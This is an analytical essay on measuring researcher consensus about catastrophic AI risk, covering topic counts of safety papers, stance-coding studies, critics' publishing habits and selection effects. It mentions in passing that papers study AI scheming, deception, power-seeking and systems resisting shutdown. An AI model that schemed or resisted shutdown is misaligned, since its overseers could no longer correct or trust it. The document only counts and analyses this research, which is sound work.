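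No one seems to have asked AI researchers to rate their own papers for a position on catastrophe. Copying the climate method exactly might not help much, because authors would be rating what their papers say rather than what they believe. A researcher who invented a jailbreak defence could put the risk of extinction at 20% and still truthfully rate the whole paper "no position". The surveys do record what researchers believe, but they are anonymous, so the answers are not linked to anything the researchers wrote.

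A better survey would ask each author what position a particular paper of theirs takes and how high they estimate the risk to be. It would show how often concerned and unconcerned authors stay silent, the two rates needed to apply Bayes's rule. AI Impacts found working addresses for more than 18,000 authors, so the main obstacle would be getting enough of them to answer. Mentions of catastrophe may be so rare that even 2,778 responses would include only a handful of papers that take a position.

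## What positions safety papers take, and where critics publish

No one seems to have coded a large sample of AI safety papers for whether they endorse or reject the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Safety papers are the obvious place to look for positions on catastrophe, since their authors have a reason to mention it and most other AI researchers don't. The closest studies recorded which subjects and harms the papers cover, and one coded the stances of a small, unusual group.

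### The subjects of 2,182 safety papers

For the largest of these studies, Silva collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences had accepted from 2020 to 2025. Seven cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics. Language models coded the papers from titles and abstracts in two stages. First, a cheap model sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It was instructed to put unclear cases in safety or ethics, because the next stage could remove papers wrongly kept but couldn't recover those wrongly dropped. A paper counted as safety only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

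The first stage produced 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second, a model with much longer instructions removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, which left 2,182. It also labeled each paper with one main subject.

| Main subject | Safety papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming | 422 |
| Training methods for alignment | 398 |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | 127 |
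| Safeguards | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 |
| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how rational agents would behave) | 37 |
| Policy, governance, strategy and forecasting | 27 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| Other | 54 |

The first three subjects account for 72% of the papers. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks the field cites in its public case are "almost absent" from its peer-reviewed research.

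The 1.3% depends heavily on which subjects count as catastrophic. Research on scalable oversight also prepares for systems that could escape human control, and much of agent foundations is about whether such systems would let people correct them. Adding these two subjects raises the total to 178 papers, or 8%. Silva's four subjects account for 101 papers, or 4%, in the count of safety papers at three conferences, which runs into 2026.

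A paper's subject does not determine its position. A researcher might test models for scheming, find none and conclude that people worry too much. Another might study how a network represents numbers because they fear that a future system will deceive its makers, but never mention that fear in the abstract. Some of the 28 papers could therefore reject the claim, and some of the 761 on interpretability could endorse it. The share of safety papers that endorse the claim could be higher or lower than 1.3%.

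Trends in subject matter are just as easy to misread. The number of agent foundations papers went from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 18% to 0.6% because the total rose from 34 to 1,282. The falling share could be mistaken for a loss of interest in the theory behind many fears about loss of control.

### What the abstracts say about harm

Silva's figures on harm are better evidence that safety papers rarely take a position. The model found no description of harm in 37% of the safety abstracts, or about 800, and an abstract that mentions no harm can hardly say that AI might cause a catastrophe.

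Most of the other abstracts described what a model does wrong. The most frequent terms included "harmful", "attacks", "opaque" and "jailbreak". A paper that reports a new jailbreak names a danger, but under the stricter rule for implied endorsement it would still count as no-position.

Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. This comparison is less useful for measuring concern about catastrophe, because the models' instructions excluded catastrophic risk on its own from social harm. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would therefore not count toward the 11%. Silva didn't record how many abstracts mentioned catastrophe, although the same models could probably have done so with little extra effort.

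### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

The study aimed to test an argument about race. Silva draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all of humanity. In Silva's view, AI safety does something similar when it treats possible extinction as a catastrophe and existing harm to Black people as mere bias.

Silva set out three expectations and the results that would contradict them, and all three expectations held. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 safety and ethics papers with a substantial focus on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some ethics papers found that toxic-language filters and alignment training methods harmed speakers of African American English. These papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, even though safety measures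 had caused it.

These results partly follow from the definitions, as Silva acknowledges. The instructions put most work on social bias in the ethics category, so few papers about race could count as safety. But that doesn't fully explain why the papers that did count almost never mentioned race. None of the 91 that tested models for harmful or untrustworthy output gave race a substantial role, even though that subject by definition includes bias.

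Silva's argument also challenges the proposition against which coders would judge papers. If the harm racism has done to Black people counts as a catastrophe, a paper on how AI continues that harm is about catastrophic risk. If only mass death, extinction or loss of control counts, the same paper takes no position. Researchers would have to choose a definition before coding, and whichever they chose, authors on one side of this dispute would object.

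Coders would find Silva's abstract hard to classify. In it, Silva objects that attention has moved from present harms to "threats framed as 'existential risks'", but doesn't say that extinction is unlikely.

### Safety research without extinction

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, provide good evidence that some people work on safety without fearing a disaster, so a safety paper does not by itself imply endorsement of the view that AI poses a catastrophic risk. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential works. They then read the results and excluded papers that were too specialised or didn't give a need for safe AI as a motive, which left 383.

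Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail when the picture is blurred or the training data contain wrong labels. Other groups covered attacks on models, systems that nobody can monitor properly, and robots or software agents that do damage while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included an unspecified number of papers that directly discussed existential risk, with theoretical arguments about how a malevolent or superintelligent AI might arise and whether people could contain it.

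They conclude that AI safety resembles safety work in aviation or medicine, and that presenting it mainly as a defence against extinction could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They add that existential risk is still an important subject for research and policy.

The search probably exaggerated the breadth of the field. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and engineering, so searching for it brought in many papers whose authors may not consider themselves safety researchers. The search also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. A narrower search would have found a larger share of papers on catastrophe. All 383 papers gave safety as a motive, but most addressed ordinary failures, so wanting a system to be safe isn't enough to show that an author fears a catastrophe.

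The two researchers later built a larger collection that included preprints from safety organisations. One of them labelled each abstract by hand with up to three risks, though these labels also describe subjects rather than positions. 282 papers concerned poor modelling choices, 120 concerned instrumental goals such as self-preservation, 37 concerned AI systems that improve themselves and 34 concerned systems that resist being switched off. Subjects related to loss of control seem to be more common outside the conferences, but they are still a minority.

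### The closest thing to a count of positions

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh based their stance coding on the larger collection, which contains 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, all retrieved by July 2025. Their study comes closer than any other to counting positions. A language model scored the papers for engagement and integration, and by those scores 95.4% were "disengaged" from the other field.

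That percentage is the share of papers that ignored research on AI ethics, not the share with no position on catastrophe. A paper could argue that AI will probably kill everyone and still be classed as disengaged. The stance coding left out all disengaged papers, which probably included many of the strongest endorsements in the collection.

A more capable model read the full texts of the other 163 papers and built up a codebook of 94 risks and remedies. It recorded each paper's stance on the ones central to its argument, producing 1,254 codings, or nearly eight per paper.

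| Stance | Meaning for a risk | Meaning for a remedy | Share of codings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | The risk is serious | The remedy is worth adopting | 70.9% |
| Qualifies | The risk is serious under certain conditions | The remedy works under certain conditions | 26.3% |
| Describes | No position | No position | 1.4% |
| Contests | The risk is overstated or misframed | The remedy is inadequate or harmful | 1.4% |

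Many of the codings behind the 71% figure concern remedies that almost nobody opposes, so the figure does not show that 71% of papers agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Two of the most frequent codes were technical safety measures, in about 98 papers, and safety tests, in about 88. A paper that recommended better tests added one endorsement to the total, just as a paper that warned of extinction did.

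Judging by the published percentages, the code for catastrophic and existential risk applied to only about 21 papers and made up less than 2% of the codings. The overall split would therefore look almost the same if all of those papers had dismissed the danger. A paper with eight codings also counted eight times as much as a paper with one, and no one independently checked the stance labels.

The model had instructions to skip any risk that a paper mentioned only in passing or as background. The climate coders kept such papers and put them under "no position", which became their largest category. The model's low share of neutral codings therefore doesn't mean that authors nearly always take sides.

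The 17 codings that contested something are suspiciously few. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 32 of the 163 papers as "radical confrontation", meaning that they tried to discredit the other field, so at least 15 of these had no contested coding. The model may have recorded blunt objections as qualifications. An author who called fears of superintelligence "hype" could also easily have been recorded as endorsing a different risk, because the codebook included the risk of misleading claims about AI's capabilities and safety. About ten of the confrontational papers received that code.

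### The catastrophe theme

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grouped their codes into 15 themes. One theme, "Anticipating catastrophe while contesting its framing", appears in about 55 of the 163 papers. Their paper charts the stances within each theme but doesn't print the numbers, so it gives no endorsement rate for catastrophic risk. The codes in this theme suggest that such a rate would be hard to interpret anyway.

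| Code in the catastrophe theme | Papers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives | 26 |
| Catastrophic and existential AI risks | 21 |
| AI power-seeking | 10 |
| Forecasts of AI progress | 10 |
| Uncertainty in assessing the risk | 8 |
| Rules based on the computing power used to train a model | 3 |

The most common code, critical examination, is a remedy that sceptics are especially likely to favour. One paper in the catastrophe theme, for example, notes that the experts who most often call AI's advance inevitable are those who would benefit from government support for it. If the model marked that paper as endorsing critical examination, it would be added to the theme's endorsements, and the total would combine papers that warn of catastrophe with papers that question the warnings.

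Only the code for catastrophic and existential risks could provide a meaningful rate, and it covers just 21 papers. If 18 endorsed the risk and three contested it, the rate would be 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 95%. The papers are also far from a random sample, since the researchers selected them for engaging with another field or combining its concerns with their own. People who write such papers probably meet more objections than most safety researchers, and may be more careful to add conditions to their claims.

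Safety and ethics papers contested or qualified technical safeguards more often than any other theme. In the confrontational papers, the dispute was more about how capable AI could become than about moral values. A coder looking for rejections can therefore expect to find claims that the technology will not work well enough to be dangerous. One ethics paper called loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". Authors who relied on that argument in 2022 may have changed their minds as AI systems became far more capable, but their papers would still be in the corpus.

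### Critics in newspapers and on social media

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the shortage of rejections in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They point out that scholars have published long analyses of how AI might destroy humanity, while people who reject the idea mostly do so in interviews, opinion pieces, blogs and social media posts. They found "hardly any scholarly publications" that developed the opposing position rigorously.

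Their examples include some prominent critics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Timnit Gebru, known for research on the harms of language models, criticised the focus on existential risk at a conference on digital rights. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, said present problems deserved full attention. The journal Nature made a similar case in an editorial, which a search limited to research articles would miss.

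The content of the objections helps explain where they appear. The most popular objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics argue that such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and leads politicians to regulate future systems instead of existing ones. Someone who believes this wants to influence the public and politicians, and a newspaper reaches them better than a machine learning conference does.

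Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument in numbered premises to make it precise enough to test. They found little evidence for its causal claims. For instance, ChatGPT explains the surge of investment in AI better than warnings about extinction do. Even a sound version of the argument would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

Swoboda and colleagues plausibly claim that critics avoid scholarly publications, but they support this with examples rather than a systematic count. Their two main examples of academic work on the danger, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, are books, which a search for research papers would also miss. Swoboda's coauthor Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The claim may still be right, but a critic might have known of more papers that dispute the danger.

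The stance study provides some independent support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 26 of the 1,775 ethics papers as confrontational, although one would most expect academic critics at these conferences. They also classed six safety papers as confrontational, and the ideas these papers opposed included the view that machines need ethics of their own. A corpus of safety papers alone would omit most academic critics, and adding the ethics conferences would bring in only a few dozen.

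### Critics as their opponents describe them

Researchers who take the danger seriously have collected many of the sceptics' arguments. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists 35 objections in six groups. Some are about timing, such as the claim that superintelligence is centuries away. Others are technical, such as the claim that people can always switch off an AI system. Yampolskiy compares people who dismiss the danger with those who deny climate change.

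The comparison assumes a consensus, which is what a count of papers is supposed to test. Yampolskiy describes scepticism as doubt about the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", and cites open letters as evidence that the consensus exists. But people who sign letters about a danger are self-selected, and AI researchers as a whole gave widely varying estimates when AI Impacts surveyed them. Yampolskiy also cites an earlier case of expert disagreement, a 2009 panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. That scepticism appeared in a panel summary, which coders wouldn't find among research papers.

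In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify the objections by the type of "mistaken thinking" behind them. They draw many from interviews, blogs and news articles. Dozens of sceptical arguments that never appeared in a paper of their own therefore enter the research literature through two surveys. Coders would mark both surveys as endorsements, because their abstracts present the risk as real and the doubts as errors to correct.

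The label "sceptic" can also be misleading. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy criticise a 2019 estimate by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that there was a 90% chance of things going well by default. If Shah expected the outcomes in the remaining 10% to be catastrophic, the same estimate could support the claim that there is at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

### Critics who did publish papers

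The exception that Swoboda and colleagues name is Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which appeared in the philosophy journal Ratio. They examine a standard argument with two premises:

1. AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans would lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent system might want something terrible.

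Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. The first requires general intelligence, which would let a system outdo humanity at everything. The second requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals a system already has. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow. A defender of the argument has to show that both premises hold for the same kind of intelligence, for instance that skill at achieving goals would be enough to take control.

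In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (Philosophical Studies, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the first premise, arguing that the growth assumptions behind a rapid rise to superintelligence have too little support. According to a summary on an effective altruism forum, one of these assumptions is that the intelligence of artificial agents has been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies that hardware has improved enormously over fifty years, while the resulting gains in intelligence have diminished. If a sudden leap is unlikely, the best-known argument for existential risk is weaker.

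Neither article clearly rejects the claim that the risk is serious. An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, and AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden leap, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A strict coder could put both abstracts under "no position". Thorstad argued more broadly in a blog post that concern about existential risk threatens to distract from present harms, but a coder who searched only journals would miss that argument.

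Other critics have published at ethics conferences and in journals outside computer science. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 conference paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argued that fears of loss of control assume AI works better than it often does. They also cite a 2024 article in the journal First Monday by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued that a focus on future threats obscures present ones. Finding these peer-reviewed rejections would require searching well beyond the machine learning conferences.

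A difference in publishing habits could greatly distort the count. Suppose 600 researchers consider the risk serious and 400 don't, and that 10% of the first group and 2% of the second say so in a paper. The corpus would contain 60 endorsements and 8 rejections, so 88% of the papers that take a position would endorse the view, compared with 60% of the researchers.

The real distortion could be smaller, because people who fear a catastrophe also do much of their writing on forums and company websites rather than in papers. Its size depends on how much more often they put their view in a paper than critics do, which nobody has measured. Adding newspapers and blogs to the corpus would bring in more critics, but also researchers who resign in protest and chief executives who warn about their own products.

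## Who writes safety papers

Even if critics published as readily as everyone else, safety papers would overstate how many AI researchers are concerned, because concern is a reason to work on safety. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions*, a post on an effective altruism forum, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10% and gives that as its author's reason for doing technical safety research. Later selection can add to this effect. Funders and training programmes choose among those who want to enter the field, and may prefer people who share their concern. Once inside, researchers mostly talk to colleagues who are also worried, and those who stop worrying may leave.

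### What selection does to a count

Let c be the share of all AI researchers who are concerned, meaning that they think the risk is serious enough to justify work now. Let a be the chance that a concerned researcher enters safety, and b the chance that an unconcerned one does. The share of safety researchers who are concerned is then

ca / (ca + (1 − c)b).

Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, 10% of them concerned, and that 20% of concerned researchers and 0.5% of the others enter safety. Then 200 concerned researchers and 45 others would enter, so 82% of safety researchers would be concerned. If 40% of all researchers were concerned instead, 800 concerned researchers and 30 others would enter, and 96% of safety researchers would be concerned. Quadrupling the concerned share of the whole field would therefore raise the concerned share of safety researchers by less than 15 percentage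 points.

| Concerned share of all researchers | Concerned share in safety if a = 20%, b = 0.5% | If a = 20%, b = 5% | If a = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 31% | 10% |
| 40% | 96% | 73% | 40% |
| 70% | 99% | 90% | 70% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If concerned people are 40 times as likely as others to enter safety research, safety researchers will be nearly unanimous at almost any level of concern in the wider field. Their views are more informative about the wider field if the ratio is four. Anyone who knew the ratio could estimate the whole field's level of concern from the safety researchers' views, but nobody seems to have measured it.

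Differences in publishing habits would make the problem worse. If 10% of concerned safety researchers and 2% of unconcerned ones stated their view in a paper, the endorsement rate would be 96% in a field where one researcher in ten was concerned, and 99% where four in ten were.

As more researchers become concerned, the size of the safety field changes more than the level of agreement within it. In the example, the field grows from 245 people to 830. But new jobs and grants would also make it grow, so we can't tell from its growth how many researchers are concerned.

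### Philosophers of religion

*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares three surveys in which 61% to 73% of philosophers of religion believed in God, against 12% to 24% of other philosophers. One of the surveys covered 931 philosophers, including 47 philosophers of religion. Its percentages imply that about 25% of the theists specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with 1.6% of everyone else, a ratio of about 15 to 1. If people concerned about catastrophic risk were likewise 15 times as likely as others to specialise in AI safety, they would make up 63% of the field if 10% of the population it draws from were concerned, and 91% if 40% were.

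These figures can't show whether people chose the subject because they already believed or came to believe through studying it. De Cruz therefore asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 139 whose answers she analysed, 44% mentioned their religious identity, experience or upbringing as a reason. Only 7% wanted to defend or spread their views. A third had a philosophical interest in the questions, which a believer or an atheist might have.

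Seventeen people had gone from religious belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief. If studying the arguments had produced the theist majority, many more people should have moved towards belief than away from it. Selection is the better explanation, although the survey relied on volunteers' memories and would have missed anyone who lost their faith and then left the field.

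Philosophers have argued about how much this majority should count. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012), a blog post about earlier results, describes a debate over whether atheist specialists should become less confident and whether outsiders should defer to the theists. The main reply was that self-selection and biased evaluation of the arguments could explain the majority. A sceptic could say the same about a high endorsement rate among AI safety papers.

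The reply removes a reason to defer to the experts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. AI safety researchers also have a source of evidence that philosophers of religion mostly lack, because they can test whether AI systems deceive people or resist correction, and the results could contradict what they expected when they joined the field.

### How people enter AI safety

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024; first version 2023), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how AI safety recruits people and produces knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single community with shared values and methods. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge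 reinforce each other.

An imaginary computer science student illustrates the usual path into safety research. Before publishing anything, the student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of humanity and decides to work on reducing the risks from AI. But the student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety research only in spare time. The path that brings concerned people into safety research also leads some of them into capabilities research, where a count of safety papers would miss them.

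The study supports the claim that selection happens, but it doesn't measure how many safety researchers took this path. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. The description of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarises Ahmed's view that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws milder conclusions from the same research, citing it for the community's reliance on trust and reputation and for the danger that everyone will come to think alike. It proposes rules that would make the community's claims easier for outsiders to check.

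People inside the field describe recruitment in similar terms. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and attributes much of this growth to active recruitment and training. It tells would-be recruiters that "dedication to the cause is critical", because committed people find it easier to inspire others. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post, warns that recruiters have an incentive to bring people in "without worrying as much about whether our arguments are solid".

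Training programmes can be selective. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. A small group of donors close to effective altruism funds MATS and similar programmes. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the field's funding more credible.

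None of this proves that the programmes select for belief. A programme that admitted people only on programming skill would still produce mostly concerned researchers if most of its applicants were concerned. But informal hiring probably increases their share further. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. This gives an advantage to people who have spent years in the community's forums and social circles, and they are also the most likely to share its views.

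### Who works with whom

If colleagues reinforce each other's views, it matters whether safety researchers also work with people who disagree. The best data on who they work with come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers by 20,690 authors from 12 conferences, then traced who had written papers together. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

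The camps are AI safety and AI ethics, so the figure doesn't show how often safety researchers work with capabilities researchers. The figure is also less extreme than it looks, because the two camps are about the same size and around 51% of collaborations would stay within one camp if researchers chose co-authors at random. People also tend to write papers with others who study the same subject, whatever they believe about it.

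The 83.1% figure may leave out many of the people who connect the two camps. Roytburg and Miller restricted the author network to 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used keywords from both fields. The within-camp rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics combine to give exactly 83.1% if every collaboration counted joins two people who each belong to only one camp. This suggests that the calculation excluded people who had used keywords from both fields or assigned each of them to one camp.

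The divide is smaller when measured by chains of co-authors. Chains of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

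Roytburg and Miller provide good evidence that safety researchers rarely write papers with ethics specialists, who include many of the academic critics of claims about existential risk. This separation could protect safety researchers' shared beliefs from criticism. The study doesn't show that it does, because it classified people by the words in their papers rather than their opinions, and because researchers can read and argue with people they never write papers with.

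### Newcomers without ties to the community

The count of safety papers at three machine learning conferences includes data on who funded the research and where its authors worked. The team searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. The team obtained the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, and roughly 600 of them (26%) had a confirmed connection to at least one name on the list.

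Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, only about 5% of the total. The next most frequently credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51. MATS led more papers than any other organisation, with 48.

Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 came from tracked organisations, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but the overall totals imply that the share was about a third for 2019 to 2025 combined. The established community publishes more each year, but researchers outside it have increased their output much faster.

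The decline is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of connections, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. A fixed list could also omit new organisations, and people who learned about AI risk in a campus group may never mention the group in their acknowledgments. The list includes Mila, a large academic institute in Montreal where many people work on other subjects, so a connection doesn't establish that an author is worried about AI risk.

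If most people who write safety papers have no connection to the community's funders and programmes, those institutions can't have caused most of the agreement among them. This weakens the charge of self-selection, but it also makes writing a safety paper weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because many of the newcomers may have entered the field for other reasons.

Safety has become fashionable among students. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that it was a "super, super hot topic". In 2024, Saphra and a co-author explained the popularity of one kind of interpretability this way: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Such attractions raise b in the formula. In a field where 10% of researchers were concerned, if b rose from 0.5% to 5% while a stayed at 20%, the share of safety researchers who were concerned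 would fall from 82% to 31%.

The most committed researchers may also avoid conferences. Transformer reports that the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at mainstream venues. Some answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said that they were too busy or didn't know how to write such papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write. A corpus of conference papers would therefore contain more newcomers and fewer committed researchers than one built from safety forums. Applying the same codebook to both could produce different endorsement rates even if no individual's opinion differed between them.

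### Learning, and selection in other fields

Defenders of safety researchers can reply that people become concerned by studying the evidence. Doctors who specialise in a disease often take it more seriously than other doctors, partly because they know more about it. The surveys that link knowledge of the risk to greater concern can't show whether the knowledge causes the concern, since worried people may read more about the risk.

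A forecasting tournament offers some evidence against rapid learning. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 forecasters with excellent records and 89 experts make predictions about catastrophic risks. The participants went through four stages of discussion, as Rose Hadshar and the institute describe. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The two groups differed more about AI than about any other risk. But the participants had established opinions and argued for a few months, and a student who spends years on safety research may be easier to persuade.

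Capabilities researchers are also a selected group. People who expect advanced AI to kill people have a good reason not to build it, and those who already build it have salaries and reputations to protect. Transformer quotes a former OpenAI researcher saying the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Capabilities papers would therefore be a poor source of neutral opinion even if they discussed risk.

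When concerned researchers move into safety, the concerned share of the rest of the field falls only slightly, because safety is small. In the example where 40% of all researchers are concerned, the share rises to 96% within safety and falls by five points elsewhere, to 35% (3,200 of 9,170 researchers). The formula doesn't include people who avoid AI research because they fear it, and their number is unknown.

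People in every field also tend to choose it because the subject interests them. De Cruz compares theists who study religion to sports fans who study the philosophy of sport. A count of safety papers would underrepresent sceptics even if they found AI risk as interesting as believers do, because people rarely devote a career to a danger they consider imaginary. Atheists have more reason to enter philosophy of religion than sceptics have to enter safety, since atheists can build a career on arguing against God's existence.

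Critics make the same charge against climate scientists. It is weaker against those who study ice cores or ocean currents, because a and b are probably close for them, and the formula returns c when the two are equal. Selection therefore can't easily explain the agreement among these relevant experts, which is 92.8% by Tol's count. AI research has no obvious equivalent group. Some interpretability researchers may come close, since curiosity can be reason enough to study how neural networks work, but their papers seldom address catastrophe.

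### Separating selection from learning

To tell whether people in safety research were already concerned about catastrophic risk or became concerned after entering the field, researchers would have to record their views before they enter and again some years later. If 80 of 100 newcomers were concerned on arrival and 85 were five years later, selection would explain nearly all of the agreement. If the number rose from 40 to 85, most of the agreement would have developed after entry.

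MATS would be a good place to start, because it receives far more applicants than it can accept. A team could survey all applicants when they apply, then follow those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed. The two groups should begin with similar views, so a later difference would show what the programme had changed. The answers would have to be confidential and hidden from the selectors, or applicants might exaggerate their concern. The team would also have to track people who leave AI safety, because agreement in the field can rise just because doubters leave.

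A survey could ask current safety researchers about their past views, as De Cruz asked respondents about theirs. Two coders sorted those respondents' accounts of changing beliefs with a kappa of 0.74, so free-text answers like these can be coded fairly reliably. People may misremember what they used to think, but their answers would still give a first estimate of how many safety researchers were worried before they joined the field. Ahmed and some of the same co-authors have also studied how alignment researchers work, according to a talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Interviews of that kind could include the question.

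A before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of evidence from that of social pressure, since both would make people more concerned after they join. Researchers could help by writing down before an experiment how its possible results would change their estimate of the risk. If they lowered their estimates after reassuring results as readily as they raised them after alarming ones, their agreement would deserve more weight.

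## The result under different counting rules

The calculation below shows how much the result of counting AI papers would depend on the rules. It uses the number of papers accepted at three machine learning conferences and the seriousness claim, which is that the risk is large enough to justify work now.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the corpus | 55,794 | Counted |
| Safety papers among them | 2,328 | Counted by a language model |
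| Safety papers with an explicit position | 5% | Assumed |
| Other papers with an explicit position | 0.1% | Assumed |
| Papers that reject the claim | 3 | Assumed |

On these assumptions, about 116 safety papers and 54 others take a position, or 170 in total. The remaining 55,624 papers (99.7%) take none. If no paper calls the risk uncertain, the endorsement rate is

167 / (167 + 3) = 98.2%.

This is very close to the 97.1% in the climate study, although a third of the climate abstracts took a position and only 0.3% of these papers do. The assumed 5% may be too high. Only 34 of the safety papers are about governance, strategy or forecasting, so reaching 5% would also require more than 80 technical papers to discuss explicitly how serious the risk is.

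### One change at a time

Each row after the first changes one rule and leaves everything else as it was.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Use by people who think the risk is high | Use by people who think it is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit positions only | 167 / 170 | 98% | Papers that address the risk nearly all take it seriously | Only people who already believe in the risk write about it |
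| Share of all papers | 167 / 55,794 | 0.3% | The field neglects the danger | Hardly any researchers consider it serious |
| 30 critical articles added from elsewhere | 167 / 200 | 84% | Most papers endorse the claim even after a search for critics | Experts dispute the risk |
| Half of the silent safety papers count as implied endorsements | 1,273 / 1,276 | 99.8% | Agreement is as strong as on climate change | The coders assumed what they set out to measure |
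| A quarter of the endorsements count as uncertain because they are conditional | 125 / 170 | 74% | Three in four papers endorse the claim without conditions | Many supposed endorsements are hedged |

The 98% is the closest equivalent to the climate figure, but it is misleading without the qualifier "of papers that take a position". Selection could produce the same 98% in a field where only one researcher in ten was concerned.

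Both sides could quote the 0.3%, because it can be read as a sign of either neglect or disbelief. It also depends entirely on the assumed 5% and 0.1%. If ten times as many papers took a position and split the same way, the endorsement rate among them would still be 98%, but endorsing papers would rise to 3% of all papers.

The 84% comes from a search that adds critical articles from journals and ethics conferences but no endorsements from the same places. If a wider search found 150 endorsements as well as the 30 critical articles, the rate would be 317 out of 350, or 91%. The figure of 30 is also an assumption, though its order of magnitude is plausible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 26 papers from two ethics conferences as confrontational, and some of those would not reject the seriousness claim.

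If coders added 1,106 implied endorsements, including the 30 outside critics would lower the endorsement rate only from 99.8% to 97.5%.

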